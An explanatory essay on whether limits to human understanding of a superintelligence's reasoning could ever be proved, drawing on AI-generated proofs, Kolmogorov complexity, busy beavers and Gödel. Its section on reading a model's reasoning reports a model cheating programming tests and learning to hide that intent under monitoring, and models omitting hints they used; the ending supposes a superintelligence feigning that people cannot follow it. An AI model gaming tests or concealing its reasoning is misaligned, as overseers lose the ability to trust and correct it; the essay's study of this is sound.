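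Mathematicians also had trouble reading the papers. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (late November 2026), Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said that if a stranger had emailed him some of them, he would probably have deleted them. Melissa Lee of Monash University said a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. But Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile said the papers he looked at cited other authors better.

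A paper can be hard to read because its ideas are deep or because it is badly written, and two months is too short to tell which. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about the shape of three-dimensional spaces, in 2002 and 2003, and other mathematicians took about three years to write out the details. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops on the new results. If experts can turn the proofs into arguments they can teach, the difficulty lay in the writing or in the time needed. Repeated failure would be some evidence, but not proof, of a deeper obstacle.

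A later result shows more clearly that people can be convinced by a proof without fully understanding it. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They had checked that the Lean code, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

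Even this proof extends techniques that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. If he is right, the model did something that people could have done with more effort. Its success is little evidence of whether people could follow a mind whose methods did not build on human ones.

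Computers have continued to check proofs sooner than people do. On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs of a 1979 conjecture about which algebraic expressions are hard to compute. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), both came with Lean proofs, and Anthropic's passed three independently written checkers. At the time of that report, no one had yet documented a full check by human mathematicians.

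### Reading a model's reasoning

Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing how an AI found it. People who let an AI act for them often have nothing comparable to check, so they may want to read its reasoning. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a person or a second program can search these for signs of error or bad intentions.

A model's written reasoning may leave out what decided its answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer, such as a note that supposedly revealed it. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

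Penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning can make this worse. The same year, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks by tricking the tests, and often wrote that it intended to do so. When they penalised it in training for writing such thoughts, it learned to leave them out but kept cheating.

OpenAI has since reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of earlier models. In the 2025 experiments, the thoughts missing from the written reasoning were as simple as "the note says the answer is C", and anyone would have understood them if the model had written them down. Astra's reasoning could therefore be harder to monitor without being too deep for people to understand. With a far more capable system, an observer might be unable to tell whether a missing thought was simple or one she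 could not have followed.

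## Whether a limit on understanding can be established or only suspected

People who fail to follow a superintelligence's reasoning may have reached a limit of the human mind, or they may only need more time or a better teacher. The failure feels the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires showing that understanding is impossible. How to show that depends on the kind of impossibility.

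| Claim | What would establish it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unprovable in a stated system | A proof about that system | Peano arithmetic cannot prove Goodstein's theorem |
| Undecidable by any algorithm | A proof that such an algorithm would lead to a contradiction | The halting problem |
| Infeasible within given resources | A proof that every method needs more steps or memory | Presburger's arithmetic of addition, for long statements |
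| Beyond any human mind | An exact account of what human minds can do, and a proof that it is not enough | None so far |

Mathematicians have established many claims like those in the top three rows, because each specifies exactly what someone may use, whether certain axioms, an algorithm, or a limited number of steps. Many claims of infeasibility are still only suspected, such as the claim that nobody can quickly break the codes that banks use. A claim about every human mind is even harder to establish, since nobody has specified what a human mind may use.

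### Proving that no short description exists

A limit on understanding would be easier to establish if it depended only on length. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of 0s and 1s is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints the string and stops. A million 0s have a low complexity, because a one-line program prints them. So do the first million binary digits of π, which look patternless but can be calculated by a short program. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million, because even the shortest program that prints it has to contain roughly the whole record. Changing the programming language changes these lengths by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other.

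Anyone can prove that a string has a short description by producing one. *Kolmogorov complexity in perspective* (2008) describes a search for the shortest one. The search runs all the programs shorter than the string for longer and longer, and keeps the shortest one that has printed the string so far. It finds the right answer after finitely many steps, but nobody can calculate when, because a shorter program that is still running may yet print the string.

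In the early 1970s, Gregory Chaitin proved that formal systems are no better at this. His theorem is:

For every consistent formal system *F* with enough arithmetic, there is a number *L* such that *F* cannot prove that any particular string has complexity greater than *L*.

The proof is easiest to follow with numbers:

1. Write a program that goes through the proofs in *F* one by one. It looks for a proof that some string has a complexity greater than 20,000. If it finds one, it prints that string and stops.
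2. The program has to contain the axioms and rules of *F*, the code for the search, and the number 20,000, which takes only 15 binary digits. Suppose that this comes to about 10,000 bits.
3. If *F* contained a proof of the kind the program is looking for, the program would find one and print the string.
4. A program of 10,000 bits would then have printed a string that, according to *F*, no program of up to 20,000 bits can print.
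5. *F* could confirm this by following the program's steps, so it would contradict itself. A consistent *F* therefore contains no such proof.

Yet nearly every string of 30,000 bits has a complexity greater than 20,000. There are 2^30,000 such strings and fewer than 2^20,001 programs of up to 20,000 bits, and each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in 10^3,000 is an exception. *F* can prove this too, but it cannot prove of any particular string that its complexity is greater than 20,000.

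The real bound depends on the system and the programming language. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) suggests that the complexity of ZFC might be 5,000 bits, while *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) gives a rough upper estimate of 100,000 for most natural choices. In *The Limits of Mathematics*, which uses a version of Lisp, the bound is only a few thousand bits above the complexity of the axioms.

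Chaitin took his theorem to mean that a system cannot prove theorems much more complex than its axioms. Panu Raatikainen's main objection, according to *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010), is that the bound depends strongly on the choice of programming language, so it is a poor measure of how much a system can prove. Chaitin's principle is also false if taken literally, because arithmetic proves that *x* = *x* for every whole number *x*, including numbers far more complex than its axioms. *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?* revises the principle so that it holds, by subtracting a statement's length from its complexity. So the theorem gives no reason to think that complicated truths are generally out of reach for people who reason from simple axioms.

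### From strings to explanations

A scientific explanation is somewhat like a short program. Newton's laws and a few measurements can replace long tables of planetary positions, much as a program for π can replace a long list of digits. The comparison suggests that people can show something has a short explanation by giving one, but may never be able to prove it has none. If so, nobody could prove that a superintelligence's reasoning was too complicated to explain briefly. They could only report that they hadn't found a brief explanation.

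However, the comparison is only an analogy. A program counts as a description of a string only if it reproduces every digit, whereas an explanation can leave out most details, just as an account of the tides can leave out individual waves.

The reason for Chaitin's limit does not carry over either. His theorem holds because a short program may run for any length of time before it prints the string. If the program had to finish within a trillion steps, *F* could rule out short descriptions by running every short program for that long. An explanation for people has a similar time limit, because they have to take it in within a lifetime. There are finitely many texts of up to 3,000 characters, so someone could in principle check them all and confirm that none explains a given idea. Chaitin's theorem doesn't rule out this search, but it is infeasible because the number of texts has more than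 4,400 digits. It would also require an exact test of whether a text explains the idea, and nobody has one.

People can be confident of something without a proof, though. Someone who tosses a coin 30,000 times can be practically certain that the resulting string has a complexity greater than 20,000, even if *F* can never prove it, because she knows how the string arose. People could be equally confident that an idea had no short explanation only if they knew as much about how the idea arose.

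### Busy beavers

The busy beaver numbers, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, show how questions that anyone can understand pass from solved to unsolved to unprovable. The number BB(*n*) is the most steps that any Turing machine with *n* states and two symbols takes before stopping, among those that do stop when started on a blank tape. No algorithm can calculate BB(*n*) for every *n*. If one could, it would be possible to determine whether any such machine ever stops by running it for BB(*n*) steps and checking whether it was still going, and no algorithm can determine this for all of them.

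The first four Busy Beaver numbers are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. Proving that this is BB(5) required showing that every five-state machine that runs longer never stops. An online collaboration, many of whose members were amateurs, completed the proof in 2024. The proof, described in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025), decides whether each of 181,385,789 machines stops. The proof assistant Coq, a program similar to Lean, checked the whole proof.

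BB(6) is far larger. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, a contributor known as mxdys proved in June 2025 that it is larger than the third number in the following sequence. The first number is a tower of eight 10s, which means 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, and so on. Each later number is a tower with as many 10s as the number before it. By 30 October 2026, researchers still had to decide whether each of 608 machines ever stops, counting equivalent machines as one.

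One of these machines, Antihydra, in effect carries out a simple calculation. It starts with 8 and repeatedly adds half of the current number to it, rounding the half down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on. It also keeps a counter that starts at 0 and goes up by 2 for every even number and down by 1 for every odd one. Over the first six numbers, the counter goes to 2, 4, 6, 5, 7 and 9. Antihydra stops if the counter ever reaches −1.

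BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* reports a simulation of 2^38 steps, about 275 billion, by which point the counter had passed 137 billion. If odd and even numbers came up at random with equal probability, the chance of the counter ever falling back to −1 would be less than one in a number with 28 billion digits. People who study these machines therefore say that Antihydra "probviously" (a blend of "probably" and "obviously") runs forever. But the numbers are not random, and a proof would have to show that the pattern of odd and even numbers produced by repeated multiplication by 3/2 never brings the counter to −1. Mathematicians have made little progress on similar problems for decades. Brubaker, in *why busy beaver hunters fear the antihydra*, compares the problem to the Collatz conjecture, that repeatedly halving even numbers and tripling odd ones and adding 1 always leads to 1.

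Antihydra prevents us from determining BB(6) only because nobody has proved whether it halts. Anyone who can halve a number can understand the question, and nobody has shown that ZFC can't settle it.

Logicians have proved that ZFC, if it is consistent, cannot settle whether some larger machines halt. Some of these machines search ZFC's proofs for a contradiction and stop only if they find one. In 2016, Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson described such an undecidable machine with 7,910 states. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists smaller ones, with 745 states in 2023 and 432 in August 2025. In October 2026, several people working with AI models reduced the number from 335 to 215 in ten days. The rules of a 215-state machine fit into about 4,200 bits, the size of a paragraph of text.

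If ZFC is consistent, it therefore cannot prove the value of BB(215). If it could, there would also be a proof in ZFC that the 215-state machine is still running after BB(215) steps and so never stops. This would prove ZFC's consistency within ZFC, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. The proof of BB(5) uses nothing beyond ZFC, so the first busy beaver number that ZFC cannot determine is between BB(6) and BB(215), inclusive. Aaronson has conjectured that it is BB(20) or earlier.

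This limit is relative to ZFC, and stronger systems can settle whether the 215-state machine halts. If a superintelligence announced the value of BB(6), it might be able to give people a proof that Lean could check. If it announced BB(215), the proof would need axioms beyond ZFC, and people would have to decide whether to believe those axioms.

### Gödel's disjunction

Some problems might be unsolvable in every system that people could ever come to accept. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel called such problems absolutely unsolvable. He argued that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or some problems about whole-number solutions of equations are absolutely unsolvable, or both.

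The argument imagines an ideal mathematician who never makes mistakes and has unlimited time:

1. Suppose that some machine produces exactly the mathematical statements she can prove.
2. Everything she can prove is true, so the machine's output is consistent.
3. By Gödel's first theorem, there is a truth about whole numbers that the machine neither proves nor refutes.
4. She cannot prove or refute it either, so it is absolutely unsolvable.
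5. So either no machine matches her, or something is absolutely unsolvable.

Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that no problem is absolutely unsolvable, but he did not claim to have proved either. He did call it a "mathematically established fact" that either the mind surpasses every machine or some problems are absolutely unsolvable. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, examines whether this disjunction is established, using assumptions about an ideal mathematician that Reinhardt and others had made precise. The ideal mathematician knows every truth of elementary logic, draws every conclusion that follows from what she knows, is never wrong, and, when she knows something, knows that she knows it. Reinhardt proved the disjunction from these assumptions and standard ones about arithmetic and truth.

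The same assumptions cannot settle either half, because two different mathematicians satisfy them. One knows every truth that can be stated in the language of the assumptions, so no machine matches her and no problem is absolutely unsolvable for her. The other is equivalent to a machine, so some problems are absolutely unsolvable for her. Reinhardt proved that this second case is consistent with the assumptions. Carlson showed that this mathematician might even know she is equivalent to some machine, which makes it harder still to argue from these assumptions that people are not machines.

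In 1994, Penrose gave a new argument that the mind surpasses every machine. The argument requires a theory of truth that applies to sentences that mention truth, and such sentences easily lead to paradoxes. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, built a system to test the argument and found two steps illegitimate because they use sentences that are neither definitely true nor definitely false. *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* (2021) replies that those sentences can be correctly interpreted as statements of arithmetic.

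Koellner doubts that the question is well posed, because people disagree about how ideal the ideal mathematician is. Most truths of elementary logic have more symbols than the observable universe has particles, so a mathematician who knew them all would be very unlike a person. Facts about such a mathematician would be weak evidence about what people can understand in a lifetime.

People could suspect that certain famous problems are absolutely unsolvable, but nobody could ever prove it. Suppose someone proved that no mathematician, however much time she had, could ever refute Goldbach's conjecture. If the conjecture were false, a mathematician with enough time could find an even number that was an exception and check it. The proof would therefore also show that there was no exception, so the conjecture would be true and the problem would have been solvable after all. The same reasoning applies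 to any problem that a single counterexample would settle, including whether Antihydra stops.

### A truth that nobody could know

In 1963, the philosopher Frederic Fitch published a short proof that there are unknowable truths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002) traces the argument to an anonymous referee's report from 1945. Alonzo Church was identified as the report's author sixty years later.

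The argument assumes only that some truth is never known. Suppose that an even number of raindrops fell on Königsberg on the day Gödel announced his theorem, and that nobody ever knows this. Now consider the following sentence:

*An even number of raindrops fell on Königsberg that day, and nobody ever knows it.*

1. The sentence is true, by assumption.
2. Suppose that someone knew it. She would then know both halves.
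3. Since she knew the first half, someone would know that the number was even.
4. Since people can know only what is true, the second half would also be true, so nobody would know that the number was even.
5. This is a contradiction, so nobody could know the sentence.

So if any truth is never known, some truth is unknowable. This is awkward for philosophers who hold that every truth could in principle be known, because it commits them to saying that every truth is known at some time. They have proposed many ways to block the argument. Neil Tennant, for example, applies their principle only to statements that someone could know without contradiction, which excludes Fitch's sentence.

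The argument reveals no interesting barrier, because nothing about the raindrops was beyond anyone's understanding. With enough instruments, someone could have counted them, and the sentence would then have been false. The sentence itself is also easy to understand.

Fitch's argument does not give a superintelligence an advantage over people either. If a superintelligence counts the drops and never tells anyone, it may know that the number was even and that no human being ever knows this. No human being could know both of these things. But a woman who hides a coin under the floor and never tells anyone may know that it is there and that no superintelligence ever knows this. Each can know a truth that the other cannot, without being more intelligent.

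### Comte's stars and du Bois-Reymond's riddles

In 1835 Comte claimed that astronomers could learn the shapes, distances, sizes and motions of the stars but never, by any means, their chemical composition. Chemists at the time needed a sample to analyse a substance, and nobody could fetch one from a star.

The evidence that would refute him was already available. Some twenty years earlier, Joseph von Fraunhofer had spread sunlight into its colours and mapped more than 500 dark lines among them. In 1859, two years after Comte's death, Kirchhoff explained that chemical elements in the sun's outer layers cause the lines, each by absorbing light of particular colours. By comparing the lines with the colours that heated elements gave off in the laboratory, he and Bunsen could tell which elements the sun contains. Comte was right that nobody could fetch a sample, but he wrongly concluded that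 every method would fail because the ones he knew did.

The German physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond made a more careful claim in an 1872 lecture. He said that people do not know, and never will know, what matter and force are or how matter gives rise to consciousness. His Latin word *ignorabimus* ("we shall not know") became a slogan. In 1880, he extended his list to seven riddles, but thought that some, such as the origin of life, might be solvable.

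Du Bois-Reymond supported the claim about consciousness by imagining a mind that knows the position and motion of every particle in a brain. That mind could calculate everything the brain will do, but he thought it still could not see why those motions should come with a feeling of pain or the smell of a rose. Scientists still have no agreed explanation, so nobody has refuted him as Kirchhoff refuted Comte. But his argument applies to the imaginary mind as much as to people, so if it is sound, a superintelligence would not understand consciousness either.

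Hilbert rejected the slogan, at least for mathematics. He told a congress in Paris in 1900 that every definite mathematical problem must have a solution and that in mathematics there is no *ignorabimus*. Gödel later refuted Hilbert's hope for a single formal system that would settle every mathematical question. People often say he refuted the 1900 claim too, but he did not show that any particular problem is beyond every method. Hilbert also counted a proof of impossibility as a solution. His tenth problem asked for a method to tell whether any given equation of a certain kind has whole-number solutions. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can do this, which by Hilbert's standard solved the problem.

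Squaring the circle shows how a suspected limit can later be proved. The task is to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a compass and straightedge. In 1775, the Paris Academy of Sciences decided to stop examining attempts because so many had failed, but nobody proved the task impossible until Ferdinand von Lindemann did in 1882. He could prove it because the rules specify exactly which lines and circles are allowed, and mathematicians had worked out which lengths these can produce. Comte had no comparable list of the methods future astronomers might use.

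### What it would take to rule out understanding

One person understanding an idea is enough to show that people can. When a grandmaster explained what AlphaZero's bishop had achieved by provoking a pawn, nobody needed a theory of the human mind to conclude that a person could grasp the plan. Proving that an idea is beyond human understanding is harder, because it would require ruling out every lesson, notation and comparison that might help. That would take a model of human understanding as precise as the rules for compass-and-straightedge construction.

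Turing's machine is a precise model of how people calculate, but not of how they understand, and any limit it sets on people also applies to computers. The experiments with graphs and chess positions found limits specific to people, but they don't show what someone could understand after ten years of study with good notation.

A complete simulation of a person's brain would be a much better model. If engineers had one, along with an exact test of whether someone understands a certain idea, they could in principle try every text a person could read in a lifetime on the simulated reader and see whether she ever passed the test. The search would be finite because a person who read for eight hours a day for sixty years, at 250 words a minute, would read about 2.6 billion words. If each word comes from a vocabulary of 10,000, the number of different texts of that length has about ten billion digits.

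Nobody could carry out that search, but there might be a shortcut. Shamir's theorem implies that a superintelligence with unlimited computing power could convince people that no text would work by answering their questions, without their having to trust it. A real superintelligence would not have unlimited computing power, but it might find an ordinary proof that people's computers could check. People would then know that this reader could never understand the idea by reading, even though they did not understand it themselves. So a limit on human understanding could, in principle, be established.

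The simulation may be easier to get than the test. The man in Searle's Chinese room would pass a written test in Chinese without understanding the language. A better test would ask people to explain the idea in their own words, apply it to new cases and say where it stops working. Teachers judge such answers using their own understanding of the subject, and nobody has turned that judgement into an exact rule. If no person understood the idea, only the superintelligence could judge the answers, and people would have to trust its marking.

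Even a successful proof would apply only to one reader and one way of learning. She might do better by working with others, or by using a notation that did not yet exist. Other people's brains differ from hers, and future brains may differ more. Extending the proof to all of humanity would mean modelling every way people might learn, including ways nobody has invented.

For the foreseeable future, the best evidence would therefore be a record of failure. A superintelligence might teach people many difficult ideas, then fail to teach another after years of trying different explanations on different students. That would be a good reason to suspect a limit, and a better one than Comte had, because the teacher would understand the answer and would have tried methods that people had not thought of. But the failure would be good evidence only if the superintelligence was really trying to explain.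 One that preferred to keep its reasoning to itself could claim that people were unable to follow it.
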